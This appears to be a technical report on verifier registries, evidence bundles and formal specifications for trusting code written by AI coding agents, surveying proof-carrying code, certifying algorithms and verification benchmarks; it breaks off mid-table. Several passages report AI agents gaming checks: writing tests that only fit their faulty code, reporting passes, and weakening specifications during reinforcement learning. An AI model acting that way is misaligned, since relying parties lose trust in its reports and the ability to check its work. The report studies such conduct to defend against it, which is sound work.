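# Verifier registries and evidence bundles for machine-generated programs

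## What verifier registries and evidence bundles are for

A verifier registry is a maintained list of approved tools for checking programs. It records each tool's version, what the tool can establish, the assumptions its results depend on, and whether it is still approved. An evidence bundle accompanies one program and contains the material such a tool needs to confirm or reject a claim about that program. Together they are meant to give people some grounds for running a program they have neither written nor read. Interest in the combination has grown with AI coding agents, systems built on language models that write and change software with little supervision.

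Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The agent delivers it along with several thousand lines of other code, and nobody will read every line. The function starts with 0 as the largest value and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. It correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8 and 5, but for −4, −2 and −9 it returns 0, which is not in the list. The agent also wrote the tests, which used only positive numbers, and reported that they all passed.

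The *program* here is the exact text of the function. The *specification* is a precise statement of what the program must do, usually given as conditions on its inputs and outputs (here, roughly, that the result is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it). As *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code generation, explains, a unit test checks a particular value, such as whether *f*(3) equals 5, while a specification describes the behavior for all valid inputs. The agent is the *producer*, the party that wrote the program and supplies the evidence. A *verifier* is any tool that returns a verdict on whether a program meets a specification. The developer, who has to decide whether to run or merge the function, is the *relying party*.

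### Why nobody reads every line

Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it is merged, used to keep up with the writing of code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to luck, because experienced engineers happened to read code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

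GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype that GitHub's research group built with Microsoft Research and presented in November, starts from the same problem. An agent can ship a whole feature in one sitting, often tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, which reviewers then skim and approve in the hope that it works. At five seconds per line, reviewing 100,000 lines would take about 139 hours, or more than three working weeks.

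GitHub Next argues that the obvious substitutes for reading code have their own faults. A written plan does not bind the agent, which may skip an edge case without anyone noticing until something breaks. Tests written by the agent are little help because they tend to match the code it wrote rather than the code the team wanted. The list function above is a small example of this. Even good tests cover only a few of an enormous number of possible inputs. The agent can also be asked to prove its own code correct, but a model that writes its own specification tends to produce weak statements that are provable but rule out almost nothing. GitHub Next calls this "vibe verification" and considers a green checkmark on the wrong specification worse than none, because people take it for assurance.

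GitHub Next bases its argument on experience and reasoning, not measurements. The widths in its chart of where reviewers' time goes are marked as illustrative, and the group is presenting a tool meant to fix the problem. But the complaint is common. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of changes awaiting review as the new constraint on software teams, and reports one response, Anthropic's Claude Ship, a set of agents that do the reviewing. This speeds up review, but the relying party must then trust a second model's opinion unless it comes with something they can check. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) describes the human owner's job as now "reviewing evidence and not just diffs" (a diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes). Osmani's evidence is mostly tests of various kinds, and a registry and a bundle are a stricter version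 of the same idea.

### Why the producer can stay untrusted

The relying party does not have to believe the agent, because for many claims a justification is hard to find but easy to check. The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, by a former doctoral student of the computer scientist George Necula, explains why this holds for formal proofs. Such a proof is a sequence of steps, each of which uses a rule from a fixed list. Finding the sequence may be intractable, but checking it only requires confirming that each step uses its rule correctly. The essay adds that the author of a piece of code usually understands it better than the recipient does, so making the recipient analyze it from scratch is wasteful.

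For the list function, somebody has to find the statement that after each step, the running best is the largest of the numbers read so far. The verifier then only has to check that this statement is true after the first number, that one more step of the loop keeps it true, and that at the end of the list it amounts to the specification. The faulty version fails immediately because its running best is still 0 after it reads −4. The verifier rejects a false statement whether the agent that supplied it was honest, confused or hostile.

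The gap between finding a proof and checking it is easier to see in a large program than in a ten-line function. When people wrote proofs by hand, the proof for a 1,000-line compiler optimization ran to 10,000 lines and took more than a person-year of expert effort, according to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of ways to make programs justify their results. Hardly anyone could be asked to do that much work for ordinary software. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the project behind F*, a programming language designed for proofs, reports that agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. A year later, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.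 No person will read 180 million lines of proof, and nobody needs to, provided that the properties are the right ones and the verifier is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a program that violates the specification.

A relying party gains nothing from an evidence bundle if checking the evidence takes as much work as finding it. There are also some requirements that provers can't establish. GitHub Next gives user interfaces and third-party cryptography libraries as examples, and falls back on tests for them. A bundle can include tests too, but the claim they support has to be correspondingly weaker.

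### The claim

The registry and the bundle exist to support a single sentence:

> Verifier V, version k, accepted that the program with hash p meets the specification with hash s, under assumptions A.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public procedure computes from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash.

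The sentence often comes with a signature as well. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the message was signed with that key and hasn't changed since, but it isn't evidence that the message is true. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* points out that even when code comes from the party we expect, that party may be malicious, may have been compromised by an attacker, or may have made an honest mistake.

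Each of the five parts does some work, and the easiest way to see it is to leave them out one at a time.

Without V, "accepted" means very little, because a test runner that tried six lists and a prover that covered every possible list can both print "pass". Even a prover's pass can be trusted only if the prover is reliable. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) explains that a verifier's logic must be sound and its code must be correct. Researchers commonly prove the logic sound but typically leave the code unverified.

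The version also matters because verifiers are programs and have bugs. Suppose somebody discovers that one release of a verifier accepts certain false claims. A relying party who knows the verifier's name but not which version accepted each claim cannot tell which past acceptances to withdraw, and has to withdraw all of them or none.

Without p, nothing ties the evidence to the code. The producer could get a correct function accepted and then ship the one that starts at 0, which differs by a few characters.

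Without the specification s, the relying party learns only that the program meets some specification. If that specification required only that the result be in the list, a function that always returns the first number would pass.

The assumptions are the easiest part to forget. A proof about the function's source code assumes that the compiler translates that code faithfully into machine instructions. It may also assume that the list contains at least one number. A relying party who does not know about the second assumption may well call the function on an empty list, which the proof does not cover.

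The closest existing format is the *Verification summary* from SLSA, a framework for protecting the software supply chain (the route by which code gets from its authors to its users). It is a signed record of the verifier's identity, the hash of the software, the policy that the verifier applied, and a result of PASSED or FAILED. The verifier's version is optional, the policy's hash is recommended but not required, and there is no standard field for assumptions. More importantly, these summaries cover how the software was built, not what it computes. Metere (2026) points out in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* that a malicious skill (a package of instructions and scripts for an AI agent) built to SLSA's Level 3 is exactly as well attested as a benign one.

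He and Yu (2026), in *Protocol-Driven Development*, come nearer to the five-part claim. They define the evidence for an accepted program as

*E* = *H*(*P*, *I*, *V*, *R*, *t*)

where *P* is the specification (their word is "protocol", and it covers interfaces and resource limits as well as behavior), *I* is the program, *V* identifies the verifiers and their versions, *R* holds the results, and *t* records time, environment and origin. *H* is a hash or a signed statement over all of these. Their theorem then has two premises. The verifier is sound, and *E* binds together the identities of the program, the specification and the verifier and the result. It follows that an accepted program satisfies the specification, and that nobody can present the evidence as being about a different program or specification without breaking the binding.

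The proof takes a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. He and Yu state that the guarantee lapses if the verifier is unsound, if the specification omits a relevant property, or if someone compromises the binding. A registry defends against unsound verifiers, and a bundle protects the binding. Neither can make up for an omitted property, so including the relevant properties is up to whoever writes the specification.

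Without a registry, a producer could write a verifier that accepts everything and name it in the bundle. SLSA therefore tells consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, and warns that a summary gives no protection if the verifier is compromised. He and Yu put the approved verifiers and their versions into the package that the parties seal before code generation starts.

### From request to decision

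For the list function, the whole sequence goes like this:

1. The relying party states the requirement as a specification and chooses a suitable verifier from the registry.
2. The agent generates the function, together with whatever proof or hints the verifier needs. It may try many times.
3. The agent runs the verifier on its own attempts and repairs them until one passes.
4. The agent packages the program, the specification and the evidence as a bundle, with a manifest that lists every file and its hash.
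5. The relying party recomputes the hashes, confirms that the registry still approves this version of the verifier, and runs the check again.
6. The relying party accepts the program or refuses it.

The order of the first two steps matters because an agent that could not write a correct function might otherwise write a lenient specification instead. In He and Yu's scheme, the generator may not weaken or reinterpret the specification once the parties have sealed it, and any change requires a new version and a new negotiation.

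Real systems differ most in the fifth step. In Metere's design, the recipient re-runs every analysis and compares the results with the producer's. If anything fails to reproduce, the skill drops from the top rating, FORMAL, to a lower one, DECLARED, which reduces its privileges but does not necessarily exclude it. SLSA's summaries let consumers delegate the verification. The consumer checks a signature and some fields without seeing the underlying evidence, so the producer can also keep the details of its build process confidential. Delegation takes less computation and is sometimes unavoidable, but the consumer must then trust whoever ran the verifier. A bundle that the consumer can re-check is better when the amount of computation required is acceptable.

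After a refusal at the last step, the relying party knows only that this bundle does not support the claim. The function may still be correct, but the agent's hint may have been too weak for the verifier to confirm it.

### Names and ancestors

This vocabulary is not standardized, and other documents use the same words with different meanings. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, which describes an architecture for remote attestation on the internet, also has evidence, verifiers and relying parties, but its evidence concerns the state of a system. A bank's computer might use that evidence to refuse transactions with a machine not known to be in a good state. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a format for evidence bundles with a public registry that lists accepted bundles, not approved verifiers. In *External Verifier Contract* (2026), an Internet-Draft,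 a verifier is a separate process that answers "allow" or "deny" before a host program takes a privileged action for an agent, and the proof bundle is opaque to the host.

Other uses are closer to the one in this report. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs. It releases each task as a self-contained bundle, from which a reader can re-run the verifier and re-derive every recorded verdict. The software project *Open Verification Kernel* has a schema called "Evidence Bundle". It also requires every checking tool to have a declaration of what it can check, what it assumes, and what a pass or a failure means. These declarations contain much of what a registry entry needs.

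The nearest equivalents in other work are roughly these:

| Term | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Producer | attester (RFC Editor); issuer (Hill); implementation generator (He and Yu) |
| Specification | protocol (He and Yu); policy (SLSA) |
| Verifier | validator (He and Yu); backend (*Open Verification Kernel*) |
| Verifier registry | approved validators (He and Yu); roots of trust (SLSA) |
| Evidence bundle | Evidence Chain (He and Yu); receipts (GitHub Next) |

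The ideas are older than these names. Proof-carrying code, a term that Necula introduced in a doctoral thesis, contributes the idea of an untrusted producer who ships a proof with the program. Certifying algorithms, which *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* traces back to papers by Manuel Blum and co-authors from 1988 onward, contribute the certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer. Software attestation contributes the hashes and the signed statements about who did what to which file. Metere's bundle combines these ideas. It uses the same kind of signature as the supply-chain tools, but the signer vouches for verification results that the recipient can reproduce.

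## Stating the required property so that a proof of it means something

A specification usually has a *precondition*, which restricts the inputs, and a *postcondition*, which states how the output must relate to them. When a sound verifier accepts a program, every input that satisfies the precondition leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition. The proof remains valid even if the program crashes or returns nonsense on other inputs.

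*Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 189 programs in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. One of its functions removes the number at position *k* from a list. The precondition is that *k* is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, everything before position *k* is unchanged, and everything after it moves one place to the left. Given [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and *k* = 2 (positions start at 0), the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Ye and colleagues also list the wrong answers [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4]. Each violates a different clause and satisfies the other two, so a postcondition missing any one of the clauses would accept a wrong answer.

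### The list function in full

The function that returns the largest number in a list needs one precondition and two postconditions. The list is *a*, its length is *n* and the result is *r*.

- Precondition: *n* ≥ 1
- Postcondition 1: *a*[*i*] = *r* for some *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < *n* (the result is in the list)
- Postcondition 2: *a*[*i*] ≤ *r* for every *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < *n* (no element exceeds the result)

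Together these conditions allow exactly one answer for each list. Suppose that *r* and *r*′ both satisfy them. Since *r* is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds *r*′, we have *r* ≤ *r*′. The same argument with the two swapped gives *r*′ ≤ *r*, so they are equal.

Neither postcondition is enough alone. A function that always returns the first number satisfies postcondition 1, and the agent's faulty function satisfies postcondition 2 because its result is never smaller than any number in the list.

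A precondition can also be too weak or too strong. Without *n* ≥ 1, no program could meet the specification, because an empty list contains nothing to return. But if the precondition also required every number in the list to be at least 0, even the faulty function would meet the specification, because it fails only on lists made up entirely of negative numbers, which the precondition would exclude.

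In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, so any claim is provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, retell an example from another study. A model that translates mathematics into Lean received a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false step became a provable theorem.

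A weak postcondition is harder to spot than an impossible precondition because it is usually true of correct programs as well. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only *r* ≥ 0, where *r* is the result. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even on [5, 3, 7], where the correct result is 7. Accepting that program is not a verifier error, since 0 ≥ 0 is true. The postcondition is also too strong for lists that may contain negative numbers. The largest number in [−4, −2, −9] is −2, which violates the postcondition, so a verifier would reject a correct function.

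Researchers call these two faults unsoundness and incompleteness, but they disagree about which is which. *VerusEval* (2026) and Ye and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it admits only correct behavior. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Proof* call such a specification "complete". *VeriContest* uses "sound" for a specification that every correct program can meet. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this confusion.

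### What "verified" leaves open

Papers on machine-generated programs often report one number, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty and colleagues argue that this number hides three separate questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture the requirement?

They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where the keyword `ensures` introduces each clause of a postcondition. Their system keeps the specification and the implementation in separate files. The specification file defines named predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of given values. The predicate for the list function is `MaxCorrect`.

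Suppose that `MaxCorrect` is exactly right, but the implementation has no `ensures` clause. Dafny still checks that the function terminates and never reads past the end of the list, and then accepts it. Nothing connects the function to `MaxCorrect`, so the answer to the second question is no. Now suppose that the implementation has an `ensures` clause that uses `MaxCorrect`, but `MaxCorrect` requires only that *r* ≥ 0. The proof refers to the specification, but the function can still return 0 for [5, 3, 7], so the problem falls under the third question.

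Vempaty and colleagues test the second question mechanically. Let *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ be the `ensures` clauses of a method, Ids(*E*ᵢ) the names that appear in clause *E*ᵢ, and Preds(*S*) the predicates and functions that the specification *S* defines. The method passes if

*n* ≥ 1 ∧ ∃*i* ∃*p* ∈ Preds(*S*) : *p* ∈ Ids(*E*ᵢ)

The test requires at least one `ensures` clause to mention something that the specification defines. It only reads the program's text, so it takes less than ten milliseconds.

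The binding test is crude. A predicate defined as "true" for every input passes, and so does the *r* ≥ 0 version of `MaxCorrect`. The test also rejects a method with a complete specification if the agent writes the list function's two postconditions directly into the `ensures` clauses instead of using a named predicate. Vempaty and colleagues say explicitly that failing the test does not mean a proof is empty.

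The first experiment reproduced a method another group published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three collections of simple coding tasks. The last two columns in the table below are shares of the accepted programs.

| Collection | Programs | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Bound to a specification predicate |
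|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

Part of the gap between 99.1% and 1.9% comes from a naming convention that was not a stated part of the 2025 method. The 5.3% figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on names. Even if every postcondition on HumanEval was good, 94.7% of the accepted programs had none, so Dafny proved nothing general about what they return.

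The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which shows the model a method without a postcondition, followed by test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements hold when it verifies the program and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the approach, and the programs were mostly fine, since 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests. A relying party who saw only "99.1% verified" would have been right to trust most of the programs, but that figure didn't justify the trust.

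The second experiment used the group's own system, VCG, which applies the binding test during generation. Vempaty and colleagues counted only Rust programs in which every component had passed both Dafny and the binding test, and ran them on hidden tests. On a Rust version of the MBPP collection, 124 of 1,080 such programs failed (11.48%). On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

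Weak specifications are the obvious explanation for these failures, but the translation from Dafny to Rust or the test harness could also have caused them, and the experiment does not separate the causes. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which examine the precondition and the postcondition. This suggests more directly that the specifications were a problem, since many correct programs had specifications that did not match the requirement. All of these results come from one model family and from a group evaluating its own system.

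### Running a postcondition on right and wrong answers

The easiest way to look for a bad postcondition is to run it as a program on inputs paired with outputs already known to be right or wrong. The postcondition is too weak if it accepts a wrong output and too strong if it rejects a right one.

Xie and colleagues did this for VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with specifications for Verus, a Rust verifier. Their tool Post2Exe converts a Verus postcondition into an executable Rust program. To get plausible wrong answers, they had a language model write five flawed versions of each solution and made small automatic changes to the correct code. Where that did not yield enough, they altered correct outputs directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong answers and about 268 right ones.

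The tool found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong answer, although human experts had already reviewed the specifications for this fault. One belonged to a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8].

Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. People had to review the rest, which included conditions that quantify over infinitely many values. And where a reference specification exists, one can do better than sampling. Ye and colleagues first try to prove that the generated postcondition *Q̂* implies the reference postcondition *Q* on every input that the reference precondition *P* allows:

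∀*x*, *y*. *P*(*x*) ∧ *Q̂*(*x*, *y*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *y*)

If the proof succeeds, the generated postcondition is not too weak. Swapping *Q̂* and *Q* tests whether it is too strong. When no proof is found in either direction, the method uses sample inputs and outputs instead.

Benchmarks have reference solutions and reference specifications that somebody built with care. A relying party who orders a new function has neither, and must supply examples of right and wrong answers by hand. A dozen good examples are probably more useful than they seem, since a single one, the input [5, 3, 7] with the wrong answer 0, is enough to show that the specification *r* ≥ 0 is too weak.

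### Trying out programs that ought to fail

*SWE-Proof* turns 500 real bug reports into verification tasks, so each task includes a program known to be wrong, the code before the fix. The benchmark accepts a specification only if the fixed program verifies against it and the faulty one does not. If both verify, the specification does not rule out the bug it was written for.

For the list function, the known-faulty program is the one that starts at 0. The admission rule rejects a specification consisting only of postcondition 2, because the faulty program satisfies it. But the rule admits a specification consisting only of postcondition 1, because the faulty program violates it on lists of negative numbers. Nobody notices that this specification would also accept a program that returns the minimum instead of the maximum.

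*SWE-Proof* has a second mechanical check for such cases. It makes small changes to the correct program, one at a time, and requires that most of the altered programs fail to verify. For example, changing "greater than" to "less than" in a function that correctly returns the maximum of a list makes it return the minimum, which still satisfies postcondition 1 and so reveals the gap. Several language models also try to write an incorrect program that verifies. The released bundle includes the labeled programs they produce.

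A verifier can refuse a program because the program violates the specification, or only because the proof hints were too weak. In the second case, a weak specification might get credit in these results for rejecting the bug. An input on which the faulty program's output violates the postcondition would be firmer evidence than a failed proof.

None of these checks can find a requirement that the specification omits. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specifications for the *SWE-Proof* issues, only 56% passed an audit by three adversarial models, averaged over three verifiers. The main failure, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specifications described too few functions. A real fix often changes several parts of a program, and the specification would constrain one part correctly and leave the others unconstrained. The specifications rarely had the problems discussed so far, and only about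 4% were too weak for the functions they described.

### Holding the producer to the approved text

Once a good specification exists, the producer has to prove that the program meets it, not an easier one. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards based on a verifier's diagnostics. At the start of training on the benchmark DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions, depending on the model, failed an integrity check. Ma and colleagues describe this as the rate at which an untrained model rewrites a specification it was told to leave alone.

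Their remedy is to extract the specification from each submitted program and compare it with the original. The comparison works on the parsed content of each clause, so new formatting, renamed local variables and reordered clauses make no difference. A weaker postcondition, a stronger precondition, a missing clause or a narrower input type counts as a failure. The agent may add assertions inside a function body, because those are part of the proof, but not preconditions, because those reduce the inputs the proof must cover.

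The check overrides the verifier, so a complete proof of an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, while an incomplete proof of the original specification scores between 0 and 1. By the end of training, the largest model's failures on this check had fallen to near zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions when it generated code for *SWE-Proof*. Removing the reward for altering specifications evidently eliminated most of the behavior, but a relying party would still want to compare the specifications on every submission.

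An exact comparison also rejects harmless changes, such as a stronger postcondition. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) classifies each altered condition as equivalent, strengthened or weakened, but this required human analysis. It is simpler for a relying party to refuse every change and let a producer who has a reason for one ask for a new specification.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even stricter system. It turns each specification into a Lean theorem, and the agent may fill in only the proof. The theorem and the generated code around it must match the system's output byte for byte. An agent that believes a theorem is false can return it with an explanation, which gives it an alternative to cheating. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007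 problems then in the benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

Serbanuta and colleagues first had to restate every Verus specification in a form their system could translate into Lean. Restating a specification can weaken it, just as a dishonest agent can. They tested 658 of the restated specifications against the benchmark's right and wrong answers. For nearly all of the other 349, they relied on review by an agent, with a second review of samples. They found no specification that was wrong or weakened.

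### How well models choose the property themselves

Proving a given theorem has become easy, at least for problems of this size. Models have been worse at choosing which theorem to prove in the studies so far, although most of those studies used models older than Opus 5.5. On VeriContest, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description 97.51% of the time and a correct specification 57.16% of the time.

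The lowest figures come from *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents a Python program with its documentation and tests and asked for a Lean version with theorems and proofs. A language model then rated how closely the agent's theorems matched those a human curator had written for the same program, on a normalized scale from 0 to 1. Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 0.102 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.098, although every file they produced was well-formed Lean. The best of the five systems reached 0.156, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

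These are average ratings, so 0.102 does not mean that one theorem in ten matched. They also measure agreement with one curator's choice of theorems, so an agent that proved something else worth knowing would score badly. The judge is also a weak point. A conference version by Miranda and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.70 between a model judge and five human raters. The longer preprint states that the material needed to reproduce that figure is no longer available, and reports 0.61 for a different judge, with a rank correlation of only about 0.38. The numbers support the claim that agents often prove something other than what a careful person would have asked for, but they are too rough to show how often.

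A specification written after the code can repeat the code's faults. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives models faulty programs along with the requirement, and calls specifications that follow the fault "misled". A model that reads the faulty list function could easily write that the result is either 0 or in the list, and that nothing in the list exceeds it. This describes the code precisely, so the proof will succeed. The remedy in that study is to have the model work out the expected conditions from the requirement alone, before it looks at the implementation. Ye and colleagues found that showing models even a correct implementation improved their specifications little or made them worse.

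### Who should write it and who should approve it

The producer can draft the specification, and will often be the only party willing to. The relying party, or someone accountable to it, should approve the specification before the code exists.

The producer should not write the specification, mainly because it has an incentive to write a lenient one, which Tolmach and Klaus also warn about. Even an honest producer that misreads the requirement will put the same misreading into both the program and the specification, so checking one against the other won't reveal the error. *SWE-Proof* provides some evidence on this. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided, and writing and verifying its own specification first made almost no difference. With the benchmark's specification, it resolved 95.1%. Part of that gain came from learning where in the code to look, but most of it remained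 when the comparison group also had that information.

PDD Kit, a prototype from GitHub Next, builds the approval into the workflow. A planning tool reads the existing code, asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in plain language, such as "only admin accounts get admin tokens". Two reviewers must approve the record before the agent starts coding. The parts that can be formalized become Verus clauses, and if these contradict each other, the team decides how to resolve the contradiction. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that working through a specification interactively made developers significantly more accurate on benchmark problems, but lists scaling beyond such problems as an open challenge.

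In PDD Kit, reviewers approve sentences but Verus checks formal clauses, so someone still has to confirm that the two mean the same thing. Another model can help with this, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faulty Verus specifications. *SWE-Proof* acknowledges that no procedure can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention.

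A specification can be longer than the patch it covers. Ma and colleagues report a median of 117 lines for the *SWE-Proof* specifications written for the verifier Nagini, while the fixes in the underlying set of issues average 14 lines. An approver who reads all 117 lines may be no better off than one who reads the patch. The approver needs help that does not come from the producer, and correct answers for specific inputs are the easiest kind to read. Someone who has never seen Verus can still say that the largest number in −4, −2, −9 is −2 and not 0. The postcondition *r* ≥ 0 would wrongly reject −2 and accept 0.

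## Choosing the kind of evidence

Once the specification is approved, the relying party decides what evidence the producer must send to show that the program meets it. A formal proof sent with the code is among the strongest options. But nobody can supply a proof for everything, and sometimes a certificate for each answer or a simple type check is enough and takes far less effort.

### Proof-carrying code

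*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely accept machine code from an untrusted source. Whoever will run the code publishes a safety policy that states exactly what the code may do. This policy serves as the specification, though it usually requires less than full correctness, for example only that the program stays within certain areas of memory.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) works through a small example. An operating-system kernel keeps a table with one entry per process, and each entry consists of a tag and a data word. A process may install code in the kernel that reads both words of its own entry, but the code may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. The example program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word if the tag is not 0.

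The exchange goes like this:

1. The kernel's designer publishes the policy. It consists of a precondition, a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, and the rules that a proof may use.
2. The producer writes the program, computes its formula, proves the formula and sends the code with the proof.
3. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it received.
4. A small proof checker tests whether the proof is a valid proof of that formula.
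5. If it is, the kernel runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

To compute the formula, the procedure works from the last instruction back to the first. Each read or write adds a condition that the address be readable or writable, and each branch adds one condition for either outcome. Let *r* be the address of the tag, so that the data word is at *r* + 8. For the example program, the formula states that for every *r* and every state of memory,

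Pre ⇒ readable(*r* + 8) ∧ readable(*r* + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(*r* + 8))

Pre is what the kernel guarantees when it calls the program: *r* is a valid 64-bit number, both words are readable, and the data word is writable if the tag is not 0. These guarantees make the proof short. The expression *r* + 8 − 8 appears because the program finds the tag by going 8 bytes forward and 8 back. Machine arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the proof needs a rule that justifies replacing the expression with *r*. Necula and Lee's proof checker, about five pages of C, checked the whole proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

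The third step makes the scheme safe. If the kernel took the formula from the producer, a hostile producer could send a valid proof of a true but irrelevant formula.

Suppose somebody alters the package on its way to the kernel. If they delete the branch that tests the tag, the new formula requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. The old proof does not prove this, and no other proof can, because it doesn't follow from the precondition. If they alter the proof, either some step breaks a rule or the proof arrives at the wrong formula. The kernel rejects the package in all these cases.

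But if the program is changed to add 2 instead of 1, the kernel accepts it. The formula doesn't include the value that the program writes, so it stays the same and the old proof is still valid. Necula and Lee regard this as harmless because any altered program that passes still obeys the policy, and they conclude that the method needs no cryptography. That is right for the kernel, but a user who needed the word to go up by 1 gets the wrong result. That user needed either a policy that specifies the value or a hash that identifies the exact program.

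Attaching proofs to programs took little time or space even in 1996. Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The filters had 8 to 47 instructions each, and the largest took up 1,024 bytes with its proof. Producing a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help, and checking one took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Because the filters needed no safety checks while running, they were about ten times as fast as interpreted ones. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, a little over a second's traffic on the network they measured.

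Proofs can grow large for bigger programs, and *Certificate size reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code* (2010) describes keeping certificates small as one of the main challenges to using a related method in practice. A producer can leave out whatever the checker can derive with little computation. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) notes that in practice a producer need only send enough hints for a specialized checker to rebuild the full proof.

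### A certificate for a single run

Necula's proofs cover every input, so the relying party checks them once, before the program runs. A *certifying algorithm* instead produces a certificate with every answer, and the relying party checks each answer as it arrives, so nobody has to prove anything about the program itself.

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses sorting as its example. Given a list *a* of numbers, a sorting program must return a list *b* that is in nondecreasing order and a permutation of *a*, meaning it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. Checking the order takes one pass through *b*, but checking the permutation from *a* and *b* alone is essentially as hard as sorting.

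So the program also outputs a list π that states where each number came from. The relying party's validator then checks that

- *b*(*i*) ≤ *b*(*i* + 1) for every *i* from 1 to *N* − 1;
- every π(*i*) is a position between 1 and *N*, and *b*(*i*) = *a*(π(*i*));
- no position appears twice in π.

To check the last condition, the validator keeps an array of *N* flags and sets flag π(*i*) for each *i*. It rejects the answer if that flag is already set. Each check takes one pass, so the total time is proportional to *N*.

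For the input *a* = [30, 10, 20], a correct program returns *b* = [10, 20, 30] with π = [2, 3, 1], which lists the input position each number came from. A broken program might return [10, 10, 10], which is in order, with π = [2, 2, 2]. Each number matches the input at its listed position, but the validator rejects the answer at the second entry because position 2 has already been used. The validator depends only on the definition of sorting, so the same one works for every sorting program, and its soundness needs to be proved only once (the survey's version has a proof in the Ivy proof assistant).

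The relying party learns only that this particular list came out sorted. If the program fails on the next list, the validator will detect the failure, but the relying party still won't have a sorted list. That is tolerable in a nightly report but not in a flight controller. The advantage of this approach is that it takes less effort. Adding certificates to one 1,000-line compiler optimization took 200 lines of code and three person-weeks, while the conventional proof for a similar optimization, mentioned earlier, took more than a person-year.

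Certificates help only when checking an answer is easier than computing it. Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list. It could also output that number's position, which would let the relying party confirm with one lookup that the number is in the list. But confirming that no other number is larger takes a pass through the whole list, and the relying party could find the largest number in the same pass without the program.

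### Seven kinds of evidence

The table compares the main options. In the first row, "kernel" means the proof assistant's proof checker, not an operating system's kernel.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the relying party can re-check | Cost of checking | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
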